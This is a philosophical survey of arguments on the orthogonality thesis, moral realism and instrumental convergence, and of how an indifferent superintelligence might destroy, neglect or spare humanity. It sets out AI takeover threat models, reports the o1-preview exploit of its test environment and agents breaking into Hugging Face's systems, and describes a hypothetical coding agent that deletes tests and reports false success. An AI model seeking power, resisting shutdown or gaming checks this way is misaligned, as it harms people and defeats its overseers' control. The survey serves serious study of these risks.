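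He then turns to the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly cannot have, and distinguishes considering whether a claim is true from concluding that it is. A superintelligence could consider any claim that a human can, but its intelligence makes it less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list of missing thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, Häggström says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, its utility is exactly zero, so the machine rejects the claim as false in its own terms.

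But someone who says that killing everyone would be bad is not making a claim about Go. Häggström also considers versions of the claim that do not depend on the machine's goal. Killing everyone might break the Ten Commandments more often, or leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering. The machine could work out that both are true and carry on, because it cares about neither. This is a better reply because it uses words like "bad" in their ordinary sense. It allows that the machine can have every thought on the list, though those about honour and pain don't affect what it does.

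One of Cannon's readers tried to make such a mind easier to imagine. Suppose you learn that everyone in the world is in a secret prison, and that you are in a simulation whose other characters feel nothing. If white wins a game of Go in the simulation, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. You would happily bribe whoever was playing black to lose. You would not care that winning by better play is more honourable, even if you understood sportsmanship well enough to write a good essay on it.

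The story explains how an intelligent agent could treat everything except a game as unimportant. But in the story you have an excellent reason to care about the game, and a machine that simply wanted to win would have no such reason. So the story doesn't show that the machine would keep its goal after reflecting on it for a long time.

Häggström also suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, while the paperclip maximiser knows exactly what it wants. His closest human comparison is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. This comparison helps his argument less than he thinks, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and people usually regard addiction as a failure of self-control rather than unusual clarity about one's goals.

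Even if reflection would eventually change the machine's goal, the change might come too late. The reader who imagined the simulation also described a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers and proves every possible theorem about Go. Perhaps 30 million years later, it reflects on its goal and realises that Go doesn't matter.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

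Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the orthogonality thesis by distinguishing abilities from goals. Dung accepts that intelligence and moral insight may be connected. In a summary for general readers, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population, so perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong. However, many were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had reasons to leave that required no special insight.

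The philosopher Peter Railton has a more general hypothesis, which Dung also discusses, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. In support, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. He does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

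Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent wants, while moral reasoning is something an agent can do. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and at saying what it ought to do, and still have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from reconsidering its goal. Dung answers that nothing need prevent it, but that it would usually not want to change the goal, for the reason Häggström gives.

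The distinction is a good one, but it does not refute Railton's hypothesis. "Responding" to someone's pain can mean noticing it or minding it, and a skilled torturer notices it very well without minding it. But perhaps a mind can learn to notice pain reliably only if it minds pain while learning. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, critics would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks the objections he discusses do not attempt this, but Railton's hypothesis could be developed into a testable claim of this kind about how minds learn.

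Dung also has to explain why humans seem to revise their final goals so often. He suggests that our only final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are not a clear counterexample, because they still want to eat but want something else more. But if a political cause can outweigh hunger, people seem to want it for its own sake too, and they often adopt such causes after thinking about them. Alternatively, Dung suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, because current training methods may set a machine's goals independently of its reasoning.

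Goal preservation also assumes that the agent already has a definite goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen questioned this in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). If a goal is too complicated for designers to write down, the machine has to learn it, and while learning, it has to reason about what its goal should be. Petersen argued that this reasoning might turn out to be ethical, because a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. This gives more reason for hope about machines that have only partly learned a complicated goal than about a machine whose designers could specify its goal exactly, as they might with making paperclips.

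### A dispute about a word, and a forecast

Suppose a machine outwits every government, cures cancer, writes the best ethics paper anyone has read, and then turns everyone into paperclips without doubting that this is worthwhile. Häggström would call it superintelligent. A critic could say that it lacked something essential and should not be called that. They would agree about everything the machine had done, so this part of the dispute is only about what "superintelligent" means.

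The question is also partly about behaviour. Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine able to consider its situation broadly enough to threaten humanity would also be able to question its goal. If such machines generally did so, and changed their goals for the better, people would be safer, whether or not anyone called the machines rational or superintelligent.

The claim that a superintelligence would change its goal for the better needs the most support. Cannon's readers pointed out that stepping back from a goal does not always lead to the same decision. A parent playing chess with a child might decide to let the child win, or might play to win so that the child learns how hard the world is. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much more intelligent without either changing sides, because neither chose a country by reasoning. When asked what they were assuming,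 Müller and Cannon replied that the results of reflection would not be random. But a reader objected that machines might also converge, for reasons that are not random, on the view that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them.

Häggström compares these forecasts using an analogy he credits to Armstrong, in which a machine's goal is a ball that rolls across a landscape as the machine reflects. On the orthogonality thesis, the ball could come to rest almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent mind converges on morality, there is only one valley, and every ball ends up in it. There might also be several valleys, some good for people and some terrible. Designers could not then give a machine any goal they liked, but they could try to start it on a slope that leads to a good valley. Müller and Cannon give a reason to think that a machine can change its goal by reflecting, but not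 that the new goal will be good.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses the word "wisdom" for what the paperclip maximiser lacks. In his terms, a system uses intelligence to pursue a goal it has accepted, and wisdom to question whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. A wise system would also consider the long term, everyone its actions affect, and which losses it could not undo. He imagines a coding agent that, when asked to clean up a project's files, deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its developers can no longer easily tell when the code is broken.

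Chang considers the objection that wisdom is just more intelligence, because a clever enough agent would look further ahead to get what it wants. He replies in part that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and it isn't. That won't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. He also gives the example of a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and never treats the cause. This seems to help the objector, since the patient presumably wants a healthy back, and a cleverer patient would see that painkillers won't provide one. The paperclip maximiser is a better example because its lack of wisdom doesn't stop it from getting anything it wants.

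The word "wisdom" is still useful because someone who shares Müller and Cannon's intuition could call the machine superintelligent but unwise. That is clearer than denying that a machine capable of outwitting everyone is superintelligent. Chang concludes that engineers will have to build wisdom into machines because it will not follow from intelligence. That is a prediction about how machines will turn out, and having a separate word for wisdom cannot settle whether it is correct.

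### The argument from moral truth

Müller and Cannon did not rely explicitly on moral realism, and some defenders of the orthogonality thesis have avoided the subject too. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, for example, accepts that the thesis is related to arguments about moral realism but leaves them aside because nobody can currently settle them empirically.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated moral realism as one of four possible challenges to the standard account of what a superintelligence would want. In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon he spelled out what this challenge requires, and Dung discusses a similar argument. It goes roughly as follows:

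1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would know what is right and would be motivated to do it.

Häggström calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument needs all of them:

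- **Without moral realism**, a machine might act on its moral judgements, but those judgements would have no independent truth to match. Two machines could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.
- **Without knowable truths**, the machine might never find the right answer. Intelligence does not help much where there is nothing to go on. The number of leaves that fell in a particular forest ten thousand years ago is a fact, but a superintelligence may have no way to discover it.
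- **Without moral internalism**, the machine could know exactly what is right and do something else, as Bostrom warned Yudkowsky in 1998.

Even these three are not quite enough, because an agent can have a motive and still act on a stronger one. Häggström therefore asks for a kind of internalism in which knowing the true morality *compels* an agent to act on it.

He doubts that all this is true, but admits that if it were, most of his case against Müller and Cannon would fail. That case depends on a superintelligence being able to have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which would be impossible if the argument from moral truth were right.

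### How many philosophers accept the premises

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. Dung reports the answers from specialists in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Externalism is the view that people can sincerely judge an act right without being motivated to do it.

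| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says that scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

These figures show considerable support for each premise, but the argument needs both. If the same people answered both questions, the share who favour both realism and internalism is at least 6.53 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and at most 41.18 per cent. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27 per cent (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would make the share lower. So probably no more than about a quarter of metaethicists accept both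 premises. The argument therefore lacks the support of most experts, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

### The case for the argument

Supporters of the argument say that a machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics. It would surely know, for example, that there is no largest prime number, a fact that isn't discovered by observation. If it can find truths of that sort, they see no reason why it could not find moral truths too.

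One reason is that mathematical mistakes tend to lead to contradictions. Assuming that there is a largest prime, for example, leads to a contradiction in a few lines. But someone who believes that only paperclips matter may never contradict themselves, however long they think. If bad moral views can be perfectly coherent, a machine that began with one could reason flawlessly and never give it up.

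Realists can answer that reasoning not only removes contradictions but also lets people see things they had missed. Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays might come to see that a day of the week is no reason to choose agony. To correct its goal in this way, a superintelligence would need this kind of insight as well as skill at prediction and planning, and those who expect it to do so would have to show that this insight grows with that skill.

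Supporters appeal to human history to explain how a machine could escape the desires it started with. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet they use contraception, adopt other people's children and give money to strangers. A machine built to want paperclips might likewise discover pleasure, see that it was better than paperclips and change its goal. This assumes that the machine could feel pleasure, or understand its value without feeling it. People may also overcome one inherited desire with the help of another, such as sympathy, whereas a mind that wanted only paperclips would have no other desire to help it.

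Intelligent psychopaths, who do not care about others, are an obvious counterexample. Supporters reply that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that people often fail to do what they know they have most reason to do, whereas a fully rational agent would not fail in this way. But this reply replaces "highly intelligent" with "fully rational". If a fully rational agent by definition responds to every good reason, it will be moral whenever morality gives it good reasons. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would be fully rational in that sense.

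In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) calls it "natural alignment" when an AI comes to share human values because it has discovered the same moral values. She considers this hopeful outcome possible but warns against simply relying on it.

### Weaker kinds of internalism

Many internalists hold only a conditional version of their view, which Dung also describes. They say that someone who sincerely judges an act right is motivated to do it if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, or meet some other condition. This allows for a severely depressed man who knows that he ought to visit a sick friend but cannot bring himself to care. Many internalists also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

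Conditional internalism gives much less support to the argument from moral truth. If the condition is being psychologically normal by human standards, a superintelligence might not meet it. If the condition is practical rationality, a machine unmoved by its own moral judgements is practically irrational. This kind of internalist can therefore say that the machine's neglect of humans was not rational, but that does not help to predict what the machine will do.

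A machine might be able to act morally without moral motivation. Lu distinguishes motivation from intention. Someone can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to keep it. Similarly, an AI might intend to act morally without the feelings or desires that people associate with moral motivation. If so, a superintelligence could behave well even if internalism is false. But it would still need moral intentions, and Lu's distinction does not show that intelligence would produce them.

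### Dung's amoralist

In his reply, Dung assumes for the sake of argument that strong internalism is true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, with no further conditions. His reply therefore does not depend on the weaker versions.

He then considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but does not care about it. Such a person might be a professor who writes admired papers on the duty to rescue and gives friends excellent moral advice, but walks past a drowning child because he does not want to ruin his shoes. Afterwards he says, "Of course I ought to have saved her," and feels nothing.

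Externalists use such people to argue that moral judgement does not always motivate. Strong internalists usually accept that someone like the professor can exist, but deny that he sincerely judges he ought to have saved the child. Some say he uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, perhaps to mean only what other people call obligatory. Others say he is not really competent with moral words.

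So the internalist and the externalist disagree about how to describe the professor, but they agree that he let the child drown. It is necessarily true that all bachelors are unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry; he just stops being a bachelor. Similarly, strong internalism does not prevent a superintelligence from saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

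His reply also creates a problem for the premise about knowledge. If sincere moral judgement requires motivation, then nobody can say that a machine makes such judgements until they know that it is motivated to act on them, even if it excels at ethics exams. Supporters of the argument hoped to infer from the machine's intelligence that it would know what is right, and from that knowledge that it would care. On strong internalism, they have to show that it cares before they can say that it knows what is right.

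A supporter could answer that internalism is about more than how to use the word "judgement", and that moral truth may affect minds, so that fully understanding why cruelty is wrong makes any mind want to avoid it. If so, the professor has failed to understand something that a superintelligence would understand. Dung's amoralist does not refute this claim, which is close to what Häggström's Tall Order needs. But it is a claim about cause and effect in every possible mind, and it needs its own evidence. The PhilPapers figures cannot provide that evidence, because internalism as Dung describes it is a conceptual claim about what counts as a moral judgement.

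### If moral truth does not favour humans

Even if the argument from moral truth succeeds, and a superintelligence discovers what is right and does it, people might not survive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best solution, although they do not advocate it. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Presumably, people could die out by having no more children. Dung says that if extinction really were morally good, humans probably ought not to resist it.

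Häggström takes a more specific case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. The best use of matter might then be "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so a superintelligence that followed the true morality would convert them into hedonium, along with everything else it could reach.

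This affects how reassuring the argument from moral truth should be. Häggström argues that the chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Let *t* be the probability that it is true, *r* the risk of human extinction if it is false, and *s* the risk if it is true. Then

total risk = (1 − *t*) × *r* + *t* × *s*

With the invented figures *t* = 20 per cent and *r* = 10 per cent, the total is 8 per cent if moral truth is certain to protect people (*s* = 0). If there is an even chance that it requires their extinction (*s* = 50 per cent), the total rises to 8 + 10 = 18 per cent. The Tall Order makes people safer only if *s* is smaller than *r*.

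If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but machines did not automatically follow it, their designers would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. Bostrom suggested a compromise: fill almost all of the accessible universe with hedonium, but keep a small preserve for people, such as the Milky Way. About a hundred billion other galaxies would remain for hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by roughly a hundred-billionth. A machine that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would still reject this compromise, because even that small loss would make the outcome worse.

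## 2023 to 2025: what an indifferent superintelligence would do with humans

A strict utilitarian machine would refuse to give up even the tiny share of resources needed for Bostrom's preserve for people. An indifferent superintelligence would treat people according to how many resources they take up and whether they are useful to it. Between 2023 and 2025, several writers on AI risk tried to estimate both.

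### Different goals, similar plans

Instrumental convergence is the claim that we can partly predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal, because certain means help with almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better with more energy, more computers and nobody able to switch them off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012.

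*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual examples of instrumental goals: staying in existence, gaining resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and the goal preservation described earlier. A machine that has been shut down can't fetch the coffee, for example, so it has a reason to stay in existence. Most of these goals give an agent more power to get what it wants.

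### Why it might not leave people alone

Many people accept that an indifferent superintelligence would not help humans, but expect it to ignore them, since it has no reason to go out of its way to kill them. In 2023 Nate Soares argued that it would have several:

- Living things contain energy. By burning them, the agent could do whatever it was doing slightly faster. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach, so an agent that starts faster gets more of them.
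- The agent would want the Sun's energy too. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a structure called a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if the agent never touched it.
- Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. Soares thought it would be easier to take people apart than to guard against whatever they built next.

People often ask why the agent would bother with the Earth when there is far more energy in space. Soares answered that it can take both. The Earth's energy is worth taking if the agent gets more energy than it uses to extract it.

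The argument that humans might build a rival is the weakest of the three. One reader replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using little energy compared with keeping the people alive. An agent able to enclose the Sun could presumably monitor eight billion humans. A human-built rival would be a greater concern for an AI that had only just taken over and was not yet secure.

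Soares meant the argument to apply only to a completely indifferent agent, which, like the proof-seeking agent with *w* = 0, would destroy the Earth for any gain at all. For the same reason, it would spare people if keeping them benefited it even slightly more than destroying the Earth.

### Whether people would have anything to trade

A superintelligence might benefit from trading with humans. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this misunderstands why they don't. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and mending small cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that $5 might tempt them away from foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony that size could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria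 every day, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

People would save money by hiring ants, but nobody can explain the job to them or promise to pay them. A superintelligence could talk to humans, so it would not face this obstacle. Grace adds that even someone with no useful skills can agree to get out of the way, which spares the other party a fight.

She concedes that the comparison is also discouraging in one respect, because ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. She expects people to have niche uses for a while before then.

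Domestic animals may be a better comparison, because people can communicate with them to some extent. A sheepdog does valuable work, but its owner decides what it gets in return, and breeders shaped its ancestors to suit the job. Horses also did valuable work, but their numbers fell sharply after cars arrived. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would go further and rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

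Defenders of trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, they work for 25 and 45 hours.

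So Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by leaving it alone. But the principle doesn't show that trading is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. Suppose people could use the Earth's sunlight to do work worth 1 to a superintelligence, which could use the same light to do work worth 1,000. It would then gain at most 1 by trading and 1,000 by taking the light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could make better use of the light than the superintelligence could. Trade therefore protects people only while they are unusually productive or hard to rob.

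### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². So the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy.

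But the agent might want the Sun for more than its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that the speed of an ideal computer is limited by its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. An agent might therefore prefer to take the Sun apart. Sparing people could also delay its expansion into space, because rapid industrial growth on Earth would probably make the planet uninhabitable. These rough calculations compare the costs:

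| What the agent does for people | Rough cost | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a gap for the Earth's sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | As above |
| Takes the Sun apart but lights the Earth artificially for a billion years | 1 part in 230 billion of the Sun's mass | Fusing hydrogen turns 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy |
| Starts expanding a year later | 1 part in 5 billion of the matter within reach | A reachable radius of 15 billion light-years shrinks by one light-year, and the volume by three times that proportion |
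| Supplies only the energy that human bodies use | 1 part in 475 trillion of the Sun's output | 8 billion people at 100 watts each |

The last figure is too low in practice, since growing food takes much more energy than people get from eating it. Still, all four figures are tiny, so an agent that could do these things would give up almost nothing.

An impatient agent would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose almost 1 per cent of the total from a one-month delay. An AI competing with others would also lose more, because a rival that started a month earlier might take most of what was available.

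### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in 2023 that because sparing humans would take so little, an AI that cared about them even slightly would do it. It therefore matters a great deal, he argued, whether AIs are likely to care slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* quotes a comment in which he explains that he means enough kindness to make a trivial effort for a weak species, but not big sacrifices.

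The table shows that an agent would need very little concern for humans to leave the gap. If the lost sunlight is all it gives up, it does better by leaving the gap whenever it values human survival at more than 1/2.2 billion of everything it could get from the Sun's output.

Christiano argued that such slight concern is fairly likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on, for example, protecting animals they will never see. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they are at least this kind. AI systems also learn from text written by people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for acting kindly. He therefore thought it unreasonable to be almost certain that an AI would have no such concern.

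Christiano's argument is a good one against near-certainty, but it doesn't show that slight concern is the normal result, because one species is a very small sample. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought the main reason would be conflict between humans and AIs or among the AIs, rather than an indifferent machine seeking a little more energy.

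Soares doubted that an AI's slight concern would be for the right thing. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and let most people ruin themselves as a result. Or it might enjoy having humanlike creatures around, but prefer ones of its own design. Slight concern saves people only if the AI has no better way to satisfy it. For example, if the AI values actual people at 1 and its own version at 3, and both need the same sunlight, it will replace the people, even if keeping them would take few resources.

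This is a serious objection, but people can care about an individual without wanting a better replacement. Someone who is fond of an old dog does not usually swap it for a nicer one. Christiano pointed out that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they try something else. Soares said the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep humans alive and change them to suit its preferences, although he still found it hard to believe it would treat them well.

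Yudkowsky's 2024 essay answers people who argue from the size of the Solar System alone that a superintelligence would spare the Earth. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion at the time. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give someone $77 just because he can afford it. He would if he wanted to, but the reason would then be his desire to give, not his wealth. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

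The comparison is fair to the argument Yudkowsky was attacking. It is less helpful for predicting what a superintelligence would do, because people on Earth already have their sunlight and are not asking for a gift. Most billionaires would refuse to give a stranger $77, but very few would kill the stranger for it. However, most billionaires care a little about other people's lives, and Yudkowsky assumes that the superintelligence does not.

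Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that a completely indifferent agent wouldn't give up even a small amount of resources to spare humans. They disagree about how likely an AI that escapes human control is to be completely indifferent. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that anyone who could do it wouldn't need to rely on the Solar System being large.

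Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely powerful AIs would be to spare humans in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He agrees that if all-powerful AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive, either from their own preferences or because someone else gave them an incentive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail to protect people, perhaps because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other or never got round to it. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AIs would have a small motive and that it would be enough to protect people.

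Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, once he adds the risk that AIs would kill people to seize power or would actively want them dead. He expects about half of all people to die on average. These estimates are guesses, and they depend mostly on the 85 per cent figure. A reader who accepted the general argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

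In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with him for a different reason. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because he thinks people would probably fight back if growing industry were gradually killing them. A superintelligence that would otherwise have ignored humanity might then have to choose between stopping its expansion and winning a war.

### Selfish reasons to keep people

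An indifferent agent might still spare people because doing so serves its own goals. In 2023 James Miller, Häggström and two co-authors gave reasons of this kind in an open letter to future AIs, which they hoped AI systems would find in their training data. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended the letter.

- **Tests.** The agent might be in a computer simulation that its designers built to see whether it would destroy humanity. It might also contain hidden code that would harm it if it tried.
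- **Other powerful agents.** Aliens, or another superintelligence that does care about people, might judge whether to trust it by how it had treated humans.
- **Precedent.** Distant parts of the agent's own civilisation could develop different goals, since no signal travels faster than light. If it spared its creators, it might help establish a norm that would later protect it from its own creations.
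- **Information.** Humans are an actual case of an intelligent species that evolved, so studying them might help it understand others.
- **Keeping options open.** It might later discover a use for people that it can't foresee, and bringing them back would be difficult.

Because sparing people would use so little of what the agent could have, none of these reasons has to be very strong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that someone is testing it and will shut it down for destroying humanity. If it loses everything when that happens, then by destroying people it can expect to lose a fraction *p* of everything it could have. Sparing them takes 1/2.2 billion of the same total. So it should spare them whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 2.2 billion. Even a superintelligence might find it hard to be certain enough to put *p* below that.

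The weakness of this calculation is that it counts only one of the remote possibilities. The agent could also be in a test that rewards it for using every available resource, or it could meet aliens who dislike humans. And there is some chance that people would build a dangerous rival if it spared them. It should keep them only if

expected benefit of keeping people > cost in resources + expected harm from people

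When all three quantities are around a billionth or less, nobody can estimate them well enough to say which side is larger. The possibility that the AI is being tested seems to favour people on balance, since human designers are much more likely to punish an AI for killing everyone than for sparing them. That is some reason for hope, but it would disappear if the AI became sure enough that nobody was testing it.

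The expected benefits may also not require many people. The agent could learn about human biology from a few thousand people in a shelter, and it might need only detailed brain scans to keep its options open. Soares accepts that an AI might store such scans to sell to aliens, but says people would then owe their survival to the aliens' kindness. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, far less than preserving the Earth. An agent that kept people for purely selfish reasons would choose the arrangement that provided the benefits it wanted with the fewest resources.

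Early on, an AI may have a more practical reason to spare people, because it may still depend on them to run power stations and make computer chips. If it killed everyone too soon, it might also destroy itself. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is transformative AI) considers the objection that the AI might not care about its own survival. It replies that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to achieve them, while one without such goals also has less reason to seize resources and kill people. This reason to spare people lasts only until robots can do the work.

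### How much instrumental convergence predicts

The argument so far depends on the agent wanting as many resources as it could get. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this assumption in 2024 by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires and asking which choices would be rational for it. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and choose options that gave it more choices later. He found no tendency to gather resources as such, and he concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

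Such a bias can be weak or strong. For example, a machine might have to choose between one door that leads to outcome A and another that leads to a choice between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it picks the second door two times out of three. If the second door offered 99 outcomes, it would pick that door 99 per cent of the time. But if one door offered 10 outcomes and the other 11 different ones, it would pick the larger set only 52 per cent of the time (11/21).

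Tarsney defends more of the original claim. Using several mathematical definitions of power, he shows that an agent with randomly chosen goals does tend to pursue power. But he proves that not every pair of options can be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether a laboratory or a fleet of ships is better to control may depend on the agent's goals, so knowing that the agent wants power doesn't tell us which it will choose. He argues that the prediction is more useful when one option offers almost complete control, since that option would help with nearly any goal. A superintelligence able to take over the Solar System would have such an option.

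Random goals represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, though, and developers do not choose goals at random. An agent could also have a goal that it can fully achieve, such as calculating the first billion decimals of pi and then stopping. It would want enough power to finish but would have little use for the Sun's resources.

Yudkowsky doubts that modest agents of this kind would keep people safe. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would call it a failure and build another. A single ambitious superintelligence would be enough to use up the sunlight, and a lazy one might create an ambitious assistant to save itself effort. He also thinks training AI to solve hard problems makes it more persistent. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model searched the network,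 found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer.

That model was still doing what OpenAI had asked, though in a way nobody had intended. A case from July 2026 is closer to instrumental convergence. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, working on a security evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful, without a specific plan for using it. They sought general-purpose means without being told to, though they lacked the open-ended final goal that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

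### When it would be rational to destroy, neglect or leave people

Destroying people is the instrumentally rational choice for an indifferent superintelligence if its goal is open-ended, it can take the Earth or the Sun for a net gain, and it expects to gain nothing worthwhile by keeping people. Soares's argument succeeds under those assumptions, even if the gain is small. An agent with a limited goal might also destroy people if they stood in its way and it had no easier way to deal with them.

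Neglect is rational if the agent benefits from people being alive but not from their being well. For example, an indifferent agent that feared it was being tested might leave the Earth its sunlight but never cure a disease, unless it thought the testers would mind. An agent that cares slightly about people can also neglect them. One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 by giving people a star, and gains 1,000 by using the star itself. It would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never give them a star.

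Departure is harder to justify for an indifferent agent, because one that leaves can still come back for the Earth or enclose the Sun from a distance. To have a reason to leave, it would have to expect the Earth to be more trouble than it was worth, or have a limited goal it could achieve more easily elsewhere. A superintelligence not yet sure of winning a war might also leave to avoid one, but it would then have a reason to return once it was stronger.

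## 2023 to 2026: whether a greater mind would be entitled to leave or replace humans

A superintelligence could have selfish reasons to spare, destroy or leave people, but none of these would show that it had a right to do so. Some well-known AI researchers and executives think a greater mind would do nothing wrong by replacing humanity, and a few look forward to it.

### People who welcome a successor

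The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would soon be able to carry on human culture without human genes, at which point "our DNA will find itself out of a job". In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt asked him how this would happen. Moravec expected some robots to move into space, compete with one another, become far more intelligent and eventually want the Earth for themselves. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

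When Platt called this our demise, Moravec answered that "the robots will be a continuation of us" and would no more make people extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas the people in Moravec's forecast would have lived longer if nobody had built the robots.

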